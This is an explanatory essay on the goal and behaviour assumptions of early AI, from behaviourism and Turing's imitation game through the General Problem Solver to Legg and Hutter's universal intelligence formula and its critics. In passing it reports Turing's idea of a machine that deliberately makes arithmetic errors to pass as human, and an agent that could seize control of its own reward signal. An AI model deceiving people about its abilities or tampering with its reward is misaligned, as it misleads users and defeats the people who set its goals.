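# Goals and behaviour as the measure of intelligence: two assumptions of early AI

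## What the two assumptions say and where they come from

Artificial intelligence became a field of research in the mid-1950s, when a small group of mathematicians, engineers and social scientists began trying to make digital computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving theorems or playing chess. They had no agreed theory of what intelligence is, but most of them worked with two assumptions that let them start without one.

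The goal assumption is that we can describe what an intelligent system does as the pursuit of goals, and that we can state these goals in advance and measure their achievement.

The behaviour assumption is that whether a system is intelligent, and how far, depends only on what it does or would do.

A goal, in this sense, is a condition or outcome that a system is trying to bring about. The goal assumption packs three claims about goals into one sentence, and they can come apart:

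1. There is a goal. A man humming in the shower may not be trying to bring anything about.
2. The goal is specifiable, which means that somebody can write it down before the work begins, precisely enough to decide whether the system has reached it. A novelist may work hard towards a good last chapter, and recognise it when it comes, without being able to write down beforehand what would count as one.
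3. Somebody can measure its achievement. A doctor who wants to pick whichever of two drugs will keep a patient alive longer has a precise goal. But the patient takes one drug, and nobody ever observes how long she would have lived on the other.

Chess meets all three conditions. The rules define checkmate, and anyone who knows them can see from the board whether it has happened. A lot of ordinary work is more like the novelist's chapter or the doctor's choice.

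The words "or would do" extend the behaviour assumption to things a system could do but isn't doing now. Under the assumption, a sleeping chess champion still counts as intelligent, because she would play well if somebody woke her and set up a board. The assumption rules out any difference in intelligence between two systems that would act alike in every circumstance, whatever goes on inside them.

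An internal state is any condition inside a system that helps to cause its behaviour. For example, Ana leaves home at eight each morning to catch a bus. Most people would explain this by saying that she thinks the bus goes at ten past and wants to be on it. Her thought about the timetable is a belief, an internal state that represents how the world is and can be true or false. If the bus company changes the timetable, her belief becomes false, but she goes on leaving at eight until she finds out. Her wish to be on the bus is a desire, an internal state that represents how she wants the world to be and moves her to act. Ana's neighbour also leaves at eight, but he does so to avoid the landlord, and someone watching from across the street would not see the difference.

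Someone who holds the behaviour assumption can accept that Ana and her neighbour differ, because they would act differently if the landlord moved away. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a simple machine that illustrates the same point without involving a mind. A wheel clicks through three positions, one click a second, unless somebody stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights in only one position. When the lamp is dark, an observer cannot tell which of the two dark positions the wheel is in. But if the lever stays off, the lamp comes on after one click from one of them and after two clicks from the other, so the observer can tell them apart by waiting. It is much less obvious that every mental difference that matters to intelligence must show up in behaviour.

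### Behaviourism, dispositions and operationalism

By 1950 there were several respectable precedents for discussing intelligence without discussing consciousness. The oldest was behaviourism in psychology. Early experimental psychologists had relied on introspection, in which people report on their own experience. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson published a manifesto against this method. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he proposed that psychologists stop trying to study consciousness by experiment and instead study how intelligence appears in behaviour. B. F. Skinner later excluded inner physiological processes as well.

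"Behaviourism" covers several positions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as logically distinct. Methodological behaviourism is a view about what psychologists should study. Psychological behaviourism explains what people and animals do in terms of stimuli, responses and histories of learning. Analytical behaviourism is a view about the meaning of mental words. The behaviour assumption is closest to the analytical kind, though it covers only the word "intelligent", and it does not require explaining behaviour as Skinner did. A person can hold that intelligence is entirely a matter of behaviour and still explain that behaviour by an elaborate program inside the machine.

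Watson offered machine builders a precedent for leaving experience out of the discussion, but Skinner's ban on inner processes was no use to them, because a programmer's job is to write the inner process. The psychologists who began describing thought as inner processing in the 1960s presented their work as a revolt against behaviourism, so it would be a mistake to treat early AI as a continuation of behaviourist psychology.

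In philosophy the corresponding figure was Gilbert Ryle at Oxford, who mocked the picture of the mind as a "ghost in the machine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him among the analytical behaviourists, who hold that to credit someone with a belief is to describe what she might do in various situations, not to report a state inside her. Such tendencies are called dispositions. Ana's belief about the bus is then roughly her tendency to leave at eight, to say "ten past" if a stranger asks, and to grumble if the bus pulls out early. This view is attractive to someone building a machine because, if a belief is a set of dispositions, whether the machine has beliefs depends on what it would do, and no extra ingredient has to be found or built.

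The standard objection is that, on this view, mental states could not cause behaviour. *Behaviourism, analytic* (Braddon-Mitchell, 1998) gives the example of Brad, who often behaves jealously. We would ordinarily guess that he does so because he feels jealous, and not, say, because he is rehearsing for a play. But if feeling jealous just is the tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the tendency, since nothing causes itself. Likewise, Ana's belief about the timetable could not explain why she leaves at eight.

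Scholars disagree about whether Ryle held the view at all. In *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), a blog post on the dispute, the Ryle scholar Julia Tanney denies that he was a behaviourist of any sort, while the philosopher Jason Stanley defends the usual reading. There is also little sign that AI researchers got their ideas from him. Newell, one of the field's founders, recalls in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) that the philosophy of mind was at most peripherally involved in AI's beginnings. Ryle is better evidence of what educated people could say about minds around 1950 than of where the behaviour assumption came from.

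Operationalism came from physics. The American physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure scientists use to measure it. He wrote that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). On this view, length is what one gets by laying a measuring rod along an object and counting how many times it fits. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* observes that the idea appealed more to psychologists than to the physicists for whom Bridgman meant it. Verhaegh finds from archives that Skinner and the psychologist E. G. Boring were applying Bridgman's rules to mind and behaviour at Harvard before the best-known articles on the subject appeared.

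Operationalism offered a way to avoid arguments about words. Two people who cannot agree on what intelligence is may still agree on a test and run it. But the test then defines the word, so nobody can ask whether it is a good test of intelligence. Even sympathisers objected to this. Skinner wrote that Bridgman's formula "cannot be taken literally" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* page). Bridgman himself increasingly disagreed with his behaviourist followers, according to Suppe (1998) in *Bridgman, Percy William (1882–1961)*.

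The goal assumption has a different origin. Since Descartes, many people had held that a mechanism cannot have a purpose. Newell dates the end of that doctrine, at least among researchers, to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, which proposed that engineers could build purpose into a machine through feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of the room with a set temperature and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. The set temperature fully meets the goal assumption's definition of a goal, because somebody writes it down beforehand and a thermometer shows whether the room has reached it. The study of such systems became known as cybernetics.

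Newell then argues that intelligence presupposes purpose, because "the only way to demonstrate intelligence is by accomplishing tasks of increasing difficulty". This remark contains both assumptions, since a task is a goal that somebody has set and a demonstration is something others can watch. However, it is a claim about how to demonstrate intelligence, and it takes a further step to conclude that intelligence is only what can be demonstrated. Newell also distinguishes purpose from intelligence, noting that animals plainly have purposes but strong limits on their intelligence.

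### Turing's imitation game

Turing's 1950 paper is the usual example of the behaviour assumption, but people often misremember its details. The original game has three players, a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator of either sex (C). C sits in a separate room, knows the others only as X and Y, and asks them questions. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't hear their voices. At the end C must say which of them is the man. A tries to make C get it wrong, while B tries to help C. Turing thought B's best strategy was probably to tell the truth.

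Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often with a machine in the part of A as when a man and a woman play. He substituted this question for "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He remarked that answering the old question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

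So the machine has to fool the interrogator as often as the man does. Turing was less clear about whom the machine plays against. Later in the paper, a man takes the part of B. Proudfoot notes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that some scholars read the first version literally, with the machine competing against a woman to pass as one, while the standard reading has it competing against a human of either sex. Turing allowed only digital computers into the game, but he was asking about imaginable ones, not just those that existed in 1950. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Many accounts treat this prediction as the pass mark, but Proudfoot (2024) points out in *The Turing Test* that Turing fixed neither the length of a game nor the number of games.

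Turing chose typed conversation to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He did not want to penalise a machine for losing beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Questions and answers can also cover almost any subject. His sample exchange includes a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. After about thirty seconds, the player answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he explains later in the paper that a machine built for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes. The player's aim is to seem human rather than to be right, and accuracy would unmask the machine.

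The phrase "polite convention" comes from Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt, and knows that it has written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same holds for another person. People instead adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing doubted that Jefferson would want to refuse machines the standard he applied to his colleagues. He pointed to the oral examination, which teachers already use to find out whether a pupil understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine defending the wording of its own sonnet by explaining that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's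 day.

Turing's argument applies the same standard of evidence to people and machines. It leaves open whether the evidence is equally good in both cases, since a person who assumes that her neighbour thinks also knows that the neighbour has a brain like her own. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think.

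There is strong evidence that Turing did not mean the game as a definition of thinking, although Proudfoot quotes Robert French and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who both say that he did and call the definition "operational". In a 1952 BBC broadcast Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". He also conceded in the 1950 paper that a machine might lose the game because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is quite unlike what a man does. A definition of thinking would have to cover that machine too.

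That leaves the claim that passing is sufficient for thinking, and "sufficient" can mean two things. The behaviour assumption takes it to mean that passing guarantees thought as a matter of logic, so no discovery about the machine's insides could overturn the verdict. It can also mean that passing is very good evidence of thought, as the philosopher James Moor argued in 1976. Moor could therefore withdraw the verdict if somebody opened the machine and found a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* entry similarly credits Turing only with the claim that a machine which converses as we do gives us "good grounds" to think it intelligent.

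Proudfoot rejects both the definition reading and the evidence reading. She relies on a 1948 report in which Turing described an earlier experiment. A poor chess player faces either another poor player or a person working through a chess program with pencil and paper, and may find it hard to tell which. In the same passage Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might see intelligence where another, who had worked out the rules of its behaviour, saw none. If he still held this view in 1950, he thought that intelligence depends partly on the observer and that behaviour alone does not settle it. Whether he did is the weak point in Proudfoot's argument, since her main text is two years older than the 1950 paper. Even so, only the reading on which passing the test logically guarantees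 thought commits Turing to anything as strong as the behaviour assumption, and that reading has the least support in his own words.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955, five years after Turing's paper, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a two-month, ten-man study of what they called "artificial intelligence", to be held at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the study on the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...".

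This is a stronger claim than the goal assumption in one respect, because it covers every feature of intelligence, not just goals. Anyone who believed it had little reason to doubt that goals could be described precisely. However, it doesn't address how to measure success. It is also hardly behaviourist, because describing an aspect of learning well enough for a machine to simulate it may well require describing what goes on inside the learner.

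Minsky and Rochester each attached a statement of their own plans, and both statements support this. Minsky wrote that a machine that learns by trial and error can be trained to show "goal-seeking" behaviour if it is given a criterion of "success" or "failure", which is the goal assumption in its shortest form. He added that the machine would make only very slow progress through a complicated environment without ways of abstracting from what it senses, and that he hoped it would build an internal model of its environment and try out solutions there first. Rochester described a goal as a "desired condition to be achieved in the future" that arises from the individual's abstractions together with "internal habits or drives". His problem-solver predicts what an action will lead to, compares the prediction with the goal, and acts if they match. This is close to the account of Ana and her bus,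 because it combines a belief about what will happen with a desire for one outcome.

After the workshop, a mailing list with McCarthy as its contact described the problem, "for the present purpose", purely in terms of behaviour, as making a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This definition of success is compatible with Minsky and Rochester's guesses about how to achieve it, since a researcher could judge a machine by its behaviour and still give it internal states.

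The founders also disagreed with one another, so "early AI assumed" describes a tendency rather than a shared doctrine. Newell, who warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, listed nine disputes that he dated to about 1955 alone. One, which he labelled "simulation versus engineering analysis", bears directly on the behaviour assumption, because a researcher who wants to simulate human thought has to care how a program reaches its answer, while one who wants only a good answer does not. The summary of Minsky's 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described a field of "many varied and independent efforts". Newell and Herbert Simon built the goal into their General Problem Solver, a program that looked for steps from a given situation to a stated one. McCarthy considered a problem well defined if there is a mechanical way to test whether a proposed answer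 is valid, yet in 1969 he and Patrick Hayes rejected definitions of intelligence that treat the system as a black box.

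## Intelligence defined as success at goals

### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon built the goal assumption into a working program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They wrote it with the programmer J. C. Shaw and described it to an international congress on information processing in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959). Most programs of the time dealt with one subject, such as chess or geometry. GPS kept its method separate from its information about particular problems, so the same program could look for a proof in logic or work out how to get missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat.

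Anyone who wants to use GPS first has to describe the problem in its terms:

- A state is a description of the situation at one moment, for example that a boy is at home and the family car has a dead battery.
- A goal is a description of the state that the program should reach.
- An operator is an action that changes one state into another. Most operators have preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry them out.
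- A difference is a respect in which the current state and the goal do not match. A table lists which operators reduce which differences.

The program then runs a loop that Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Pick a difference and find an operator that reduces it.
3. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and go back to step 1.
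4. If they do not hold, make them a new goal, and run the whole loop on that goal before returning to the old one.

Newell and Simon thought that people often reason like this. In their example, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. But his car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one, so he has to tell them, which he can do by telephone. Removing each obstacle becomes a new goal that serves the original one of getting his son to nursery school.

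Peter Norvig's *gps1.lisp* (1991) is a simplified GPS in which a goal counts as achieved if it already holds, or if the program can find and apply a suitable operator. Its version of the nursery problem adds that the father needs a phone book to find the shop's number, and that the shop must be paid before it installs anything. Kjellerstrand's *GPS School problem in Picat* gives the resulting six-step plan: look up the number, telephone the shop, explain the problem, pay, have the shop install the battery, and drive the boy to school. The reasoning runs in the reverse order, from the goal of getting the boy to school back to the phone book.

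Norvig's first version also has a bug. The program takes the goals one at a time and reports success once it has dealt with each. Suppose the father wants to keep his money and have his son at school. The program finds that he has money, counts that goal as achieved, and then spends the money on the battery. It still reports success. Both goals were precise and easy to check, but the program checked the first one too early.

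In GPS the goal is a stored description that guides what the program does next. If a user replaces "son at school" with "son at home", the program stops at once because the boy is already home. The stored goal therefore guides the program somewhat as Ana's wish to be on the bus guides her. Later definitions still involved achieving goals but gradually placed the goal outside the system.

### Whose goals count

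In 1976 Newell and Simon defined "general intelligent action" as intelligence of the scope that people show. Legg and Hutter (2007) quote the core of the definition in *Universal Intelligence*: in any real situation, "behavior appropriate to the ends of the system" and adapted to the demands of the environment can occur, within some limits of speed and complexity. Newell and Simon also firmly believed that a system must store and manipulate symbols to act this way, and that any sufficiently large system of that kind can be organised to do so. They kept this claim out of the definition and offered it as a hypothesis that evidence could refute.

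McCarthy defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition Legg and Hutter also quote. He specifies the computational part because people also achieve goals by other means. If one burglar gets through a door by breaking it and another by working out where the owner hides the key, only the second succeeds mainly through intelligence in McCarthy's sense. The definition fits the goal assumption well, but it fits the behaviour assumption less well because applying it requires judging how much of a success came from computation, and watching the success may not be enough to tell.

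Newell and Simon, and also McCarthy, are most naturally read as treating the goals as the system's own. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of what became the standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) instead have outside observers set the standard for success. They define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it, and they judge it by a performance measure, a rule that scores what it does. They decided against asking the agent how satisfied it was with its own performance, because some agents can't answer and others deceive themselves. People who fail to get something, for example, often say they never wanted it. For a robot that vacuums floors, the observers might count the dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, and perhaps subtract something for electricity and noise.

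Russell and Norvig define an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action it can expect to do best by the performance measure, given what it has perceived and whatever knowledge its designers built in. Because the definition depends on what the agent can expect, an action can be rational even if it turns out badly. In their example, a man crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend, and a cargo door falls off an airliner and crushes him. They say he acted rationally because he could not have foreseen the door falling.

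They add in a footnote that the agent need not represent its goals. Their example is the square-root function on a calculator. The performance measure is that the displayed number, when squared, should match the number the user typed, to about fifteen decimal places. A short program can meet this standard by starting from a guess and repeatedly improving it. The program has no wish to find square roots, and it would run the same way if nobody had set a standard for it. They even treat a clock as a very simple agent that perceives nothing and usually does the right thing.

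This makes the goal assumption much easier to satisfy. An engineer can describe a thermostat, a calculator or a person as pursuing a goal once somebody chooses a way to score them. But the description then reflects whoever chose the score at least as much as it reflects the system.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Performance measures for vacuuming and chess cannot establish which of two machines is more intelligent overall. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible agent. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, looked for common features, and arrived at this definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then defined each part of that sentence mathematically.

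The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, two coins are tossed repeatedly, and before they land each time, the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and a good player will eventually notice this and switch.

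The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy. It gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment. It gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
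- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, averaged over all the ways in which the interaction might go.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
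- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score.

The limit on total reward avoids the need to choose a fixed rate for discounting later rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the explorer only 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer is ahead by 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how much later rewards count. The usual remedy is to discount them at a fixed rate, but somebody has to choose that rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow each environment to have any timing of rewards, provided the total stays within the limit, so the timing becomes part of the problem the agent faces.

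The measure weights environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58. A test that marks 10 as the right answer rewards people for preferring the simpler rule.

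The formula gives sensible rankings in some easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it earns reward in almost nothing but chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher because it learns simple regularities in almost any environment.

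Agents that plan ahead do better still. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small immediate reward, while climbing brings nothing until the agent slides down on the next turn. Over two turns, climbing and sliding bring more than five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that looks only one step ahead will rest, apart from occasional random moves, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb.

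AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score on the scale. It weights every environment consistent with its experience by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the universal intelligence of a real machine exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this, and distinguish a definition of intelligence from a practical test, which could only sample some environments and estimate the total.

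### A small example, and the choice of machine

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 8 | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The totals are

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{8} + \frac{0.2}{32} + \frac{0.1}{256} \approx 0.119$$

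$$\Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.5}{8} + \frac{0.9}{32} + \frac{0.9}{256} \approx 0.094$$

So A counts as more intelligent, because it does better in the first environment, which carries 78 per cent of the total weight. B does far better in the other two.

Now suppose we measure program lengths on a different computer. A program that is short in one programming language can be longer in another, because one language may have a built-in command for something that takes several lines in the other. On the new machine, the first environment might have $K = 5$ and the second $K = 3$. Both agents would behave exactly as before, but A's total is now about 0.054 and B's about 0.132, so B is the more intelligent.

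Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. A theorem limits how much $K$ can differ between two reference machines. If one machine can run a translation program that makes it imitate the other, switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any $K$. A fixed number of bits makes little difference to the complexity of a very long string, but it matters more here because $K$ is in the exponent. In the example, a change of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking, and a translation program would normally be much longer than that.

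They expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and thought it had little effect on their rankings of simple agents either. They also suggested restricting the choice to simple machines, but conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to pick one. It is therefore a bit surprising that they call their measure "objective" and say that it depends on no subjective criteria.

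In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how bad the problem can get. They proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any policy a computer can carry out, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any policy can. Suppose the policy is to always press the left button. A machine can be built on which very short programs describe environments that behave normally as long as the agent presses left, but give no reward ever again once it does anything else. Those environments carry nearly all the weight on this machine, so pressing left is nearly the best thing to do. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

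Such a machine seems contrived, and probably no sensible person would choose it. The theorem also doesn't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change which of two real systems counts as more intelligent. But the formula gives no grounds for rejecting the contrived machine. Rejecting it requires a view about which environments matter, which Legg and Hutter had hoped the mathematics would supply.

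### The goal in the environment

Legg and Hutter say that the goal is implicit in the environment, because the environment determines when the agent gets a reward. Their formula has no separate symbol for it. They considered building a goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to one goal. They also considered telling the agent what to do, but many agents don't understand language. So they borrowed a solution from animal training. A trainer can't explain to a dog that it should roll over, but she can give it a treat whenever it does. She can set the dog a different task by changing what she rewards. Using rewards this way leaves open whether they can express every goal a person might have.

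The agent therefore needs no desire of its own to get a score. Legg and Hutter allow $\pi$ to be anything that produces actions, including a person pushing buttons or a program that prints the digits of a mathematical constant. The digit-printing program isn't trying to do anything in the environment, but it will collect some reward by accident, and its total is its universal intelligence.

The opposite case, an agent that understands its environments perfectly and wants as little reward as possible, is more troubling. It would need the same knowledge and foresight as AIXI to avoid reward so reliably, but it would score lowest of all, below an agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter mention such agents only in passing, when they call the random agent the least intelligent "among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". Most people would say that this agent is highly intelligent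 and has odd aims. The formula cannot separate intelligence from aims because it includes the environment's goal but not the agent's.

One possible reply is that an agent of this kind is useless. Legg and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent that has no objective, or no wish to use its intelligence. They grant that it might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. But anybody who knew the expert loser's goal could observe its intelligence by seeing how well it achieved that goal.

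Legg and Hutter also admit that putting rewards in the environment is a simplification, since the universe does not supply rewards. When a person touches something hot, the pain arises inside her, which suggests that the reward should be part of the agent. But if the agent controlled its own reward, it could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They merged the goal system with the environment because this was enough for their purposes. A person's goal system is presumably somewhere in her own head, so the three-part model could represent something like a desire, though the formula can't.

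### Skill, resources and mechanism

Many critics accept that intelligence is related to achieving goals but deny that it is the same as success. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that skill then shows little about how well the system can cope with something new. Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Under this definition, if two systems reach the same level over the same range of tasks, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent.

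Russell and Norvig had made a similar point in 1995. They imagined a clockmaker who knew that a customer would fly to Australia on a certain date and built in a mechanism to reset the clock at the right moment. The clock would do the right thing, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the clockmaker. They said that a system lacks autonomy if it acts entirely on built-in knowledge and ignores what it perceives.

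Legg and Hutter have a partial answer to Chollet. Their agents collect rewards from the first cycle, so an agent that needs a million attempts to learn a game will usually earn less than one that needs ten. They call fast learners "data efficient" and point out that such agents score higher on universal intelligence. Developers also can't prepare an agent separately for infinitely many environments. However, the simplest environments have most of the weight in the formula. In the three-environment example, an agent programmed only with a perfect solution to the first environment would score 0.125, more than either A or B. The formula also leaves out anything that happened before the first cycle, such as years of practice.

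A drawback of Chollet's alternative is that a tester has to know what the designers built into a system and how much experience it has had, which she can't learn just by watching the system take the test. Chollet keeps the goal assumption, since he still needs to score skill at each task, but he gives up part of the behaviour assumption.

The computer scientist Pei Wang objects to a different omission. He defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view AIXI is a poor model of intelligence, because it has unlimited computing power and never has to decide what to leave out of its calculations. Intelligence in Wang's sense is what a doctor in an emergency ward needs when she has to act before all the test results are in and before she has thought through everything she knows.

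Legg and Hutter reply that a clause about limited resources is unnecessary if every real system has limited resources, and otherwise wrong. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

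Wang's claim is about the kind of problem that intelligence exists to solve, and the rat, whose brain is also limited, solves that kind of problem too. The rat is therefore a good objection to dividing performance by resources, but not to Wang's definition. The point about powerful computers does count against him. Most people would call a machine intelligent if it cured diseases and proved theorems by brute calculation, or they would at least need a word for it. It seems more reasonable to treat Wang's definition as describing a different property, which matters a great deal to people who build real systems.

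Another complaint is that the formula ranks agents by what they achieve without explaining what makes them successful. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions of intelligence, including reward maximisation, and offers a seventh as an "implementation-level definition" for the others. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions, so a weather forecaster who always knows when it will rain but never takes an umbrella has the first ability but lacks the second.

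Chen borrows a standard for judging such proposals from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, they should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. A satisfactory replacement is reasonably close to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Zoologists, for example, did well to stop counting whales as fish, although this departed from ordinary usage, because their narrower concept of fish was more useful.

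By this standard, Legg and Hutter's definition does best on exactness, apart from the trouble with the reference machine. It replaces the vague phrase "a wide range of environments" with a definite set. It is harder to judge how close the definition is to the old concept. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. If a good test showed that people did worse than a simple algorithm, most people would probably decide that the formula measures something other than intelligence.

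Legg and Hutter deliberately left mechanism out of their definition. They regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and they did not want to list the capacities because a machine might succeed by means that people don't have. This is a fair reason, and researchers can still study mechanism while using the formula. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, predicts what is likely to happen and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, which is close to Chen's combination of prediction and benefit. But Chen's definition also depends on goals, since a forecast that keeps someone dry benefits her only if she didn't want to get wet.

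## Whether goals can be stated in advance

Defining intelligence as success at goals works only where somebody can say what the goals are. This is easiest for the problems that McCarthy called well defined in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956). A problem is well defined in this sense if there is a test for proposed solutions that confirms any correct one in a finite number of steps. If a proposed solution is wrong, the test may reject it or run for ever.

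A bicycle lock with a four-digit code poses a well-defined problem. An owner who has forgotten the code can test any number by setting it and pulling. McCarthy assumed that a Turing machine, which is an idealised computer, could carry out every test of this kind. If $f_m$ is the function that the $m$th Turing machine computes, then solving a problem means finding a number $n$ for which

$$f_m(n) = r$$

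where $r$ is the result that counts as success. For the lock, $n$ is a code, and $f_m(n)$ is 1 if the code opens the lock and 0 if it doesn't, so the owner wants an $n$ that gives 1. McCarthy called this inverting the function, because the solver starts from the result and looks for a number that produces it. Proofs in logic fit the pattern too. A number can stand for any text, and a machine can check whether the text is a valid proof of a given theorem.

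One way to solve problems of this sort is to try all the numbers. Some computations never end, so the machine tests each number for a limited number of steps and returns to the unfinished tests later with a higher limit. It eventually finds a solution if there is one, but otherwise it may search for ever. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay. He thought the difficulty with such searches was that they include no concept of partial success. For example, the owner of the lock can't tell by pulling on it that three of her digits are right.

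So a goal can be completely specified and still give little help in reaching it. McCarthy (1982), in *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, recalled that working backwards from the test hadn't seemed promising even when he wrote the paper in the summer of 1952. Such methods use no common-sense knowledge, and he had spent most of his time thinking about methods that did. He took up the narrower question because he couldn't make his ideas about those other methods definite enough.

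McCarthy also admitted in the original paper that some worthwhile problems are not well defined. He meant problems whose answers are more or less satisfactory, where nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. Drawing up a seating plan for a wedding is such a problem.

### Houses, fugues and chess

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, collected the conditions that people had proposed for a "well structured" problem. The problem must have a definite test for solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, the states in between, the possible moves, and any knowledge it might gain along the way. If solving the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's description must predict the effects with complete accuracy. All of this must take only a practical amount of computation.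 A problem that fails some of these conditions is ill structured.

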